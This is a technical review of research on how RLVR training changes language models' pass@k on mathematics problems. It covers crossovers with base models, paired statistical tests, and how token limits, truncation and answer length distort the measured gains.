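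These results depend on an automatic grader, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that judged each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report scores that require one, two or all three approvals, and they checked some of the grader's decisions on the hardest problems by hand. Still, a large k gives the grader more chances to accept a flawed solution, just as it gives the model more chances to guess the answer. If the grader accepts 5% of flawed solutions, and the base model reaches the right answer to a problem through flawed reasoning 20 times, there is a 64% chance that the grader accepts at least one. Requiring three approvals helps less if the grader tends to repeat its mistakes on the same text. The grader may also reject short but sound solutions from the base model, because its instructions tell it to look for missing steps.

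Wen and colleagues also explain how rewards for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that a share s of the rollouts contain sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

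Training favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does (α > β). For example, if 20% of rollouts reason soundly (s = 0.2), with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound rollouts and −0.36 for flawed ones. But a flawed rollout that reaches the right answer gets the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, pass rates on the easier training problems were mostly near 1 after 180 steps, yet a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. The argument also doesn't apply to problems on which every rollout fails.

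Guessing is therefore a good explanation for much of the crossover on AIME, but probably not for the others. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. On Minerva, the trained model showed no gain even when the grader checked the reasoning.

### When the base model runs out of tokens more often

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-evaluated nine public RLVR models and their base models at limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the nine models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, share the base model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long solutions. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's rollouts, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's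 and 2.0% of ProRL's.

Yang then tested DeepScaleR on the same problems at higher limits.

| Token limit | Base model truncated | DeepScaleR truncated | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Base model first ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | not by k = 64 |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | k = 27 |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | k = 15 |

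*Leads in percentage points.*

Raising the token limit from 8,000 to 32,000 removed 60% of DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1. Differences in truncation can easily produce an effect this large. If both models were correct in 80% of the rollouts they finished, their truncation rates at 8,000 tokens would result in pass rates of 56% and 70%.

A tight token limit can also hide a crossover. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of its rollouts, always using more than 8,000 tokens, its pass@64 on that problem is 0% with an 8,000-token limit and 73% with a 32,000-token limit. DeepScaleR had no crossover at the lowest limit because the base model could not finish some of its rarer solutions.

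ProRL's apparent advantage also shrank when the token limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000. Yang fitted a curve that predicts a problem's pass rate after training from its pass rate before. For a problem that the base model solved half the time, the fitted odds of success after training were about 26 to 1 at the lower limit and 13 to 1 at the higher one, which suggests that raising the limit halved the apparent improvement in the odds. These figures are only a rough guide, because Yang later shows that a single curve describes the data poorly.

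Truncation puts the model that writes longer answers at a disadvantage, and that can be the trained model. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens truncated about 50% of the base model's rollouts and between 61% and 82% of the two trained models' rollouts. Both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both trained models beat the base model at k = 1, and neither showed a confirmed crossover.

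The objection about truncation hardly applies to the main comparisons by Yue and colleagues. When Yang tested Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and their SimpleRL-Zoo versions with an 8,000-token limit, the limit cut off at most 1.9% of the base models' rollouts and at most 0.8% of the trained models'. Whether the crossovers in those comparisons are real depends mostly on sampling error.

### A paired test for crossovers

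Both models attempt the same problems, so Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's on each problem and averages the differences. This removes much of the variation from some problems being hard for both models. The average difference, D(k), is positive at values of k where the trained model leads and negative where the base model leads.

To test whether D(k) changes sign, Yang calculates a band that should contain the whole curve 95% of the time. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish a sign change, because a crossover involves at least two values of k, and estimates at neighbouring values are correlated because they use the same rollouts. Each round of a simulation gives every problem one random weight, which applies at every k, and records the largest standardised deviation anywhere on the curve. The level that 95% of the rounds stay below sets the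 width of the band. Yang treats a crossover as confirmed only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

At limits of up to 16,000 tokens, only one of the nine models passed, the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its band dipped below zero from k = 114, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After a correction for the number of models tested, none of the crossovers remained significant.

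Yang also assembled a set of 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Four trained models and their base models attempted each problem 128 times with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Trained model | Problems and token limit | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,060 competition, 32,000 | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
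| ProRL-1.5B | 1,060 competition, 32,000 | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 1,060 competition, 32,000 | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,060 competition, 32,000 | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | 1,000 mixed, 8,000 | +14.5 | −2.5 | only before correction |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 14B | 1,000 mixed, 8,000 | +14.3 | −1.7 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | 1,000 mixed, 8,000 | +14.8 | −2.1 | no |

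*Leads in percentage points.*

Truncation cannot have caused the two confirmed losses. It still affected 7.8% of the base model's rollouts on this set but no more than 0.7% of either trained model's, so it put the base model at a disadvantage, and the base model still won at large k. For Skywork, truncation put the trained model at a disadvantage, affecting 7.6% of its rollouts compared with 2.8% of its base model's, yet Skywork showed no confirmed loss.

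A crossover that the test does not confirm may still be real. Yang estimated that with 1,000 problems and 256 rollouts each, the test would confirm a crossover like ProRL's at 16,000 tokens only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding rollouts because, as in Milletarì and Kundu's formula, extra rollouts do not reduce the variation between problems. With about a million rollouts in total, a design with 4,000 problems detected a loss like DeepScaleR's at 16,000 tokens in 88% of simulations, compared with 49% for a design with 1,000 problems and four times as many rollouts on each.

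The SimpleRL-Zoo results are therefore weak evidence, but they point in the direction Yue and colleagues reported. All four models that Yang re-tested, including the one based on Llama, fell behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74. These are not four independent confirmations, because the models share the same problems.

The 9-point gap on Minerva is too large to dismiss as noise. The benchmark has 272 problems, so the gap is about 24 problems. If the base model solved 32 problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved eight that the base model missed, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. Yang did not test Minerva, and a loss on physics problems after training only on mathematics may not occur on other benchmarks.

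### Many improved problems and a few lost ones

Yang found that training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally hard for the base model. This complicates the natural explanation for a crossover, that training makes easy problems easier and hard ones harder. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 rollouts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Sampling noise does not explain the difference, because when Yang split ProRL's rollouts into halves of 64, the first problem had 53 and 52 successes and the second had none in either half.

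This kind of split can produce a crossover even if the average pass rate on hard problems rises. Suppose two problems each have a pass rate of 5%, and training raises one to 20% and lowers the other to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 34% | 56% | 99.9% |
| After training | 10% | 42% | 49% | 50% |

The trained model's average pass rate is double the base model's, but the base model is ahead by the time k reaches 16. More attempts help the trained model little on problems it already solves reliably, and not at all on problems it can no longer solve.

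At k = 128, with 128 rollouts per problem, D(k) is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of lost ones, divided by the total number of problems. Yang reports the losses and the net result, so the gains can be calculated from them.

| Trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 |
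| AceReason-7B | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 |

*Out of 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem.*

Yang calls the lost problems "locked" and shows that the crossovers disappear without them. At least at k = 128, they have to disappear, because the trained model cannot be behind once every problem that only the base model solved is removed. Removing the same number of hard problems without regard to the trained model's results left the crossovers in place, but this doesn't show that training made the lost problems unsolvable. Some may still have a low but nonzero pass rate, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt can fail all 128 times.

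The solutions themselves are better evidence. On the lost problems, the trained models finished more than 99% of their rollouts, so truncation did not cause the losses. Between 51% and 58% of the rollouts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. Yang also took nine problems that ProRL persistently failed and gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model. ProRL failed all 288 attempts when given up to 128 tokens of the solution, but succeeded in 44 of 256 when given 4,096. More sampling did recover nine of the 22 problems that ProRL had lost in the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, though the other 13 still had no success after 4,352 attempts.

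Yang then trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096. The program sampled the full 4,096 rollouts only for the 700 hardest problems. Four GRPO runs gained up to 23 points at k = 1 but fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096. The band confirmed the crossover in only one of the four runs. A model trained on 1,405 worked solutions gained about 12 points at k = 1 and was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at k = 4,096, with the whole band above zero. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so they don't show what much longer training would do.

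### Problems already within the base model's reach

A crossover concerns the problems a model loses through training, but the view that RLVR mainly sharpens existing abilities must also explain the problems the model gains. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

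| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model's average pass rate on these problems was almost one in four, so they were not hard in the sense that Qu and colleagues use. The model had failed them under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives each problem a single attempt. The result shows that it is misleading to call a problem newly solved when the base model has failed it only once, but it is weak evidence about problems the model fails a hundred times. None of the 29 sampled problems was out of the base model's reach, but that is compatible with a true share of up to 10% even among problems like these.

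Formatting accounts for another part of the apparent gain. Du and colleagues scored a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both with and without requiring the answer in the format that training had taught. Short training mostly improved the score that required the format. Strengthening a few of the base model's internal features, mainly those associated with layout and mathematical notation, had the same effect without training. It raised accuracy with the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model, while accuracy that ignored the format changed little. Like truncation, a formatting rule can lower the base model's pass@1 even when the two models reason equally well.

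After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy without the formatting requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues describe as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

### Training that makes more problems solvable

Liu, Diao and colleagues built ProRL in 2025 to test whether earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained for much longer and on several kinds of problem, and argued that this expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Yang's results on competition mathematics were also mixed. ProRL raised pass@1 from 60% to 72% and solved 11 problems that the base model had failed 128 times, but it failed three times as many that the base model had solved. This test covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show what ProRL gained on other kinds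 of problem.

AceReason is a stronger case. Its developers reported better pass@k for k up to 1,024, and Yang's independent test found it ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. In Yang's test, the uncertainty band for the difference was above zero only up to k = 33, so the advantage at larger k is uncertain, but neither result shows the loss that Yue and colleagues would predict.

The largest gains come from a method that also uses a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first sample up to 256 rollouts per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The model learns from those solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Cai and colleagues repeat the cycle three times. As with POPE, the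 purpose is to make the first success easier.

Across five models tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these.

The base models would have solved some of the 226 cases that only their reinforcement-trained versions solved if given another 256 attempts. But resampling alone should move about as many cases in each direction, and the number of unsolved cases fell from 538 to 350, which means only 38 went from solved to unsolved. The published counts contain errors, since several don't match the scores for the same models. Recalculating from those scores gives a drop from about 544 to 371, so the number of unsolved cases falls with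 either set of figures.

The average gain is less precise than it looks because each AIME set has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500. Solving one more AIME problem raises a model's average pass@256 by more than a percentage point.

Cai and colleagues do not report their token limit, which is a more serious gap. Some base models score surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to grade competition solutions, has a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500. A tight token limit could explain this, since reasoning models write long answers. If so, training might have raised pass@256 partly by making solutions short enough to finish.

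Even if the whole gain is real, it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to solve new problems from a stronger teacher. Cai and colleagues did not train a model on the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

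## An unchanged model measured at several token limits

Researchers can separate the effect of the token limit from the effects of training by testing the same model at different limits. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *MagicBeanStalk* with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sampling eight rollouts per problem. The model failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of the problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and on 10.6% with a limit of 64,000.

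### What eight rollouts leave uncertain

Lu and colleagues started from about 78,000 mathematics problems in open collections and kept the 15,470 that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, failed at least once. These problems are much harder than the full collection, where gpt-oss-120b failed all eight attempts on only 6.3% of problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The drop from 33.1% to 10.6% cannot be due to regression to the mean, because the problems were selected using another model's results. It is also too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of each percentage is at most 0.4 points.

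The results are weaker evidence about individual problems. The number of problems without a success fell by about 3,500, but the model may have been able to solve many of these at the lower limit too. Eight failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 31%, by the same calculation that gave 2.3% for 128 failures. If every problem had the same pass rate, an increase in that rate from 13% to 24% would reproduce both published percentages, and the model would have been able to solve every problem within 16,000 tokens. At the other extreme, about 3,500 problems may have had no correct solution that fits in 16,000 tokens. Distinguishing these cases would require many more rollouts at the lower limit.

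A re-test in the same paper shows how often the label changes by chance. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times at 16,000 tokens and sampled eight new rollouts for each from the unchanged model. It solved 118 of them (9.5%) at least once. At that rate, resampling alone would remove about 3 points from the 33.1% and add a similar number of problems that the model had solved by luck the first time.

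### Successes and failures that end normally

Lu and colleagues also record how each rollout ends, to separate a lack of ability from a lack of tokens. They say a problem has shown "in-budget solvability" if at least one rollout is correct and ends normally, before it reaches the limit.

The second condition excludes correct answers that a program extracts from unfinished text. Such answers can make up most of a score. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting the limit for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. At the lower limit, an average of 93.3% of the rollouts ran out of tokens. The other 6.7% finished, so if both averages weight the benchmarks equally, at least 25 of the 31.9 points must have come from unfinished text.

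Requiring a correct rollout to end normally within the token limit also changes which problems look useful for training. In one sample, Lu and colleagues found 862 problems with both correct and incorrect rollouts, but only 696 of them had a correct rollout that met this requirement at the training limit of 16,000 tokens.

The rule for failures is stricter. Lu and colleagues call a problem "verified hard" if it has a known solution and the model fails every rollout, with every rollout ending normally. A rollout that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more, so one such rollout disqualifies the problem. The 10.6% at 64,000 tokens includes every problem with eight failures, even if some of the rollouts ran out of tokens.

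A problem that meets the strict rule with eight complete wrong answers could still have a pass rate of up to 31%. The rule also gets harder to meet as the number of rollouts grows. If 10% of the rollouts for a problem reach the limit, all eight will finish 43% of the time, but a larger screen of 128 will almost always have at least one that doesn't. A large screen would therefore need to allow some truncation and report how much there was. Otherwise, it would keep mainly the problems on which the model quickly settles on a wrong answer.

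Failure under this rule can also depend on the prompt. For 98 hard problems, Lu and colleagues added to the prompt a worked solution to one simpler, related problem. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. Resampling alone would produce far less, judging by the 9.5% in the re-test.

### Why the limit affects hard problems most

The token limit affects accuracy most on the hardest problems. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, without further training, on eight mathematics benchmarks and on MathArena Apex-Shortlist, a set of 47 very hard competition problems.

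| Token limit | Eight benchmarks, pass@1 | Apex-Shortlist, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 49.7% | not tested |
| 16,000 | 61.3% | 1.5% |
| 24,000 | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| 32,000 | 75.9% | 16.2% |

Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens raised accuracy by about a quarter on the eight benchmarks and more than tenfold on Apex-Shortlist.

One reason is that correct solutions to hard problems are longer. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) examined eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 3,000 problems. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. The figure for hard problems is probably too low, because the average leaves out solutions that would have been correct but were cut off at the token limit. On the AIME competitions, 31% to 38% of the model's attempts were unfinished at 16,000 tokens.

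Hard problems also start with low pass rates, so they have less room to lose successes. To see how the two effects combine, take an easy problem that the model would solve in 90% of attempts with unlimited tokens, and a hard one that it would solve in 5%. Let the typical correct solution have 2,300 tokens for the easy problem and 7,400 for the hard one, with about two thirds of correct solutions between 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical length. (The calculation assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of the length.)

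| Token limit | Correct solutions that fit, easy problem | Correct solutions that fit, hard problem | Pass@8, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 82% | 15% | 6% |
| 8,000 | 98% | 55% | 20% |
| 16,000 | almost 100% | 90% | 31% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 34% |

On the easy problem, pass@8 is above 99.9% at every limit in the table, even though a limit of 4,000 tokens removes almost a fifth of the correct solutions. On the hard problem, the same limit cuts pass@8 from 34% to 6%. An experimenter who ran eight rollouts at 4,000 tokens would usually see no success and could easily conclude that the model cannot solve the problem.

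The truncation rate is a first indication of whether a higher limit could help. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends raising the limit and measuring again whenever a low score comes with many truncated answers. If almost nothing is truncated, the cause of the low score is more likely to be the model, the prompt or the program that extracts the answers. In one of the paper's examples, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens reduced the truncation rate from 3.0% to 0.2% and added only 1.1 points to an accuracy of 92.0%.

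The gain from a higher token limit depends on how many of the truncated attempts would soon have reached a correct answer, so even a high truncation rate does not guarantee a gain. In the re-test by Chakma and colleagues, there were too few such attempts to change the list of difficult prompts noticeably.

### Short and long attempts at the same problem

With one attempt per problem, a model's longer attempts are usually worse than its shorter ones, even if higher token limits help. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers to each question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the answer with the shortest reasoning improved average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing one at random. The largest accuracy gap between choosing the shortest and choosing the longest was 34.5 points.

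The ranking of shorter and longer responses can reverse with more attempts. In *DeepCompress*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) took two mathematics models and sampled 8,192 responses per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They sorted each problem's responses by length into 16 groups and calculated pass@k within each group. Shorter responses had the higher pass@1, but longer ones overtook them at pass@32, except for the larger model on AIME 2025, where the reversal needed a larger k, such as 64.

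As with the choice of temperature, this reversal comes from averaging over problems. Short responses might succeed 60% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest, for a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@32 of 50%. Long responses might succeed 30% of the time on the first half and 5% on the second, for a pass@1 of 17.5% and a pass@32 of 90%. Liang and colleagues conclude that longer responses cover more of the correct solutions, and that training which always rewards brevity may narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

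But none of these comparisons shows what would happen if the model had to write more or less, because the model's own progress determines how long an attempt becomes. An attempt that goes wrong early may be both long and unsuccessful. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 128 times and found that longer attempts were less accurate even on the same problem. In the attempts they read, the extra length typically followed an early mistake. They then cut failed attempts at several points and had the model continue. For most of the failures, the first fifth of the text was enough to make success clearly less likely than with a fresh start.

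Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this difference. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly and paired attempts that followed the same plan, with one attempt at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25. With the plan held fixed, this relationship almost disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer attempts were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained about 2 points from longer attempts, and the extra text in their successful attempts more often contained checks of the answer.

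The relationship between answer length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. Unusually long answers were a sign of failure for DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled version. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which normally writes long answers, accuracy in the longest group was 84.4%, only a few points below its best group.

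Some of the text in a long attempt may be unnecessary. Jayabahu and Adeleke estimated that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became confident in its answer after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same attempts ran to about 3,700. On their development problems, continued reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one 21.0% of the time and a wrong answer to a correct one 5.1% of the time.

Training a model to write shorter attempts is therefore very different from cutting its attempts off. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, the Qwen model that fell to 31.9% under a 2,048-token limit kept an average accuracy of 61.0% or 62.3%, depending on the training method, while writing about 2,000 tokens per answer.

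### When the remaining work first fits

A token limit can also create an apparent turning point within a single attempt. To find out when a model "gets" a problem, researchers cut a recorded attempt at successive points and sample several continuations from each. They may call the first point from which most continuations succeed a breakthrough. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) argues that this confuses two explanations. The text before the cut may contain a step that the model would rarely find again, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit within the continuation's token limit.

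Suppose a routine solution takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation is limited to 1,000. If we cut the solution at token 1,000, the model still needs 2,000 tokens to finish, so every continuation fails. If we cut it at token 2,000, the model needs only 1,000 more, and the continuations succeed. The success rate jumps at token 2,000 even though nothing special happens at that point in the solution. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per continuation, the jump would move to token 1,000.

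Bulut tested two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from MATH. Each model wrote one attempt per problem, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut each attempt at several points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut. Each continuation had up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. The budget-fit time is the first cut where at least three of the four continuations are correct both there and at the next cut.

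To find out whether the earlier text was valuable in itself, Bulut added a restart control. The model attempts the same problem from the beginning, with as many tokens as the earlier text and the continuation have together. For a cut after t tokens and a continuation of B tokens,

advantage(t) = success rate of continuations from t − success rate of fresh attempts with t + B tokens

The prefix-value time is the first cut at which the continuations meet the 75% requirement and the advantage is at least 0.5. In the example above, fresh attempts with 3,000 tokens succeed as often as the continuations. The advantage is therefore zero, so the solution has a budget-fit time but no prefix-value time.

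Bulut measured four fresh attempts at each of four token limits (1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192) and interpolated between the limits. The table shows the results for the 178 combinations of model and problem.

| Result | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations succeed from the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeed | 33 | 4 |
| The earlier text gives a large advantage | 0 | 1 |
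| Continuations succeed, but without a large advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Continuations succeed only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Continuations do not reliably succeed from any cut | 29 | 55 |

Only one of the 178 cases met the criteria for a partial solution whose value fresh attempts could not match. Two others had an advantage of at least 0.5, but a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens usually solved them too. In an early test, Ministral-3 appeared to make breakthroughs partway through its attempts, but when Bulut raised the continuation limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems continuing from the first 16 tokens.

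The fresh attempts also show that raising the token limit helped Ministral-3 far more than Gemma-4, so averaging their results would be misleading. Among problems without immediate success in the last and largest group that Bulut collected, the share that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% at 1,024 tokens to 19%, 45% and finally 79% at 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12% despite the eightfold increase. Most of Ministral-3's failures at low limits therefore came from a lack of tokens.

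A partial solution can still save tokens. Bulut examined 13 cases in which Ministral-3 succeeded when continuing from the last cut. In the nine where the totals matched exactly, continuing always did better than restarting, with a median advantage of 0.31. But fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13. These cases probably overstate the advantage somewhat, because Bulut chose them for their successful continuations.

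With only four attempts per point, individual labels are also unreliable. If the true success rate is 0.5, there is a 31% chance that at least three of four attempts succeed. Bulut added four more attempts in ambiguous cases, which removed six apparent breakthroughs and added one.

The results provide little evidence about problems far beyond a model's reach, because the largest group included only problems that the two models together solved between one and five times in six short attempts. A partial solution may matter more where fresh attempts almost never succeed. The openings that POPE provides could also be more valuable because they come from written solutions and can contain steps the model would not find, but they too leave less work to fit within the token limit.

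### Many short attempts or a few long ones

Both a larger k and a higher limit cost tokens, so researchers with a fixed total have to choose between them. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, describe a task in which short attempts are a very poor choice. The model sees a list of connections between points and must decide which of two targets it can reach from a starting point. The route contains a series of junctions, and a wrong turn can lead to a dead end. A small model that had learned to write only the shortest route succeeded about as often as random guesses at the junctions would, with probability

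1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1))

for a route of depth d. At a depth of five, this is 1 in 768, so it would take about 2,300 attempts to have a 95% chance of a success. A model that had learned to write out a full search, including the dead ends, solved the task in a single attempt.

When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the search model different token limits, making attempts longer worked better than making more of them at every total number of tokens. They note that more attempts can become the better choice once each one is long enough, and that the best mixture may differ between tasks. Counting tokens also affects the comparison, because in standard models a token late in a long attempt requires more computation than an early one.

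For pass@k, a simple rule follows from the formulas in the first section. With a total of T tokens and a limit of L, a model can make k = T/L attempts. If successes are rare, pass@k is close to k × p_L, which gives

pass@k ≈ T × p_L / L

Doubling the token limit and halving the number of attempts therefore helps only if it more than doubles the pass rate. It does for gpt-oss-120b on Apex-Shortlist, where two attempts at 16,000 tokens can raise the score from 1.5% to at most 3.0%, while one attempt at 32,000 tokens reaches 16.2%.

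The best choice depends on how long the correct solutions are. The next table divides 128,000 tokens in four ways for three hypothetical problems, each with a 5% pass rate when there is no limit. It uses the same spread of lengths as the earlier example and counts the full limit for every attempt, even if the model finishes early.

| Attempts and limit | Pass@k, typical solution 2,300 tokens | Pass@k, typical solution 7,400 tokens | Pass@k, typical solution 20,000 tokens |
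|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts of 4,000 | 74% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 16 attempts of 8,000 | 55% | 36% | 5% |
| 8 attempts of 16,000 | 34% | 31% | 13% |
| 4 attempts of 32,000 | 19% | 18% | 15% |

For the problem with short solutions, 32 short attempts are four times as likely to produce a success as four long ones. For the problem with the longest solutions, 32 short attempts almost always fail, and someone who saw only those results would probably call the problem unsolvable.

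## Models trained under a token limit and tested above it

A token limit during training determines which rollouts earn a reward, so it can change how the model writes. A limit applied only at test time just cuts off the output. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models under tight limits and tested them under looser ones. One model beat its base model by 41 percentage points at the training limit but trailed it by 22 points at eight times that limit.

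### One training run read at six limits

The researchers trained three models with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-4B had a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per rollout. Google's Gemma4-E2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which write shorter answers, had a limit of 1,000 or 2,000. The base models usually exceed these limits on AIME problems. Training ran for up to 300 steps, each with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem. A rollout that reached the limit without an answer received zero reward.

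The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Token limit at test | Base model | Trained at 8,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 1.1% | +1 |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22 |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41 |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22 |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | −9 |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22 |

Training appears very successful when both models are tested at 8,000 tokens, but seriously damaging at 64,000. The curves cross somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with a single attempt per problem, whereas the crossovers in Yue and colleagues' work appeared as the number of attempts grew.

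The table comes from one training run, and with 60 problems the 95% intervals on the higher scores are about ±10 points. But Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with three random seeds for each combination of model and token limit. In all 18 runs, the trained model scored higher than the base model at the training limit and lower at the highest test limit. They picked the version from each run that did best on validation problems at the training limit. This could have favoured short answers, but the versions from the end of training showed the same reversal.

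| Model | Training limit | Difference at that limit | Difference at the highest limit | Average answer, base | Average answer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
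| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

*AIME accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs, and answer length in tokens. The highest limit was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.*

For every model, the tighter training limit caused the larger loss. The trained models' answers also stayed, on average, close to the training limit or below it, even when the models could write many times more. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. As the test limit rises above the training limit, the base model writes longer answers and becomes more accurate, while the trained model's answer length and accuracy barely change.

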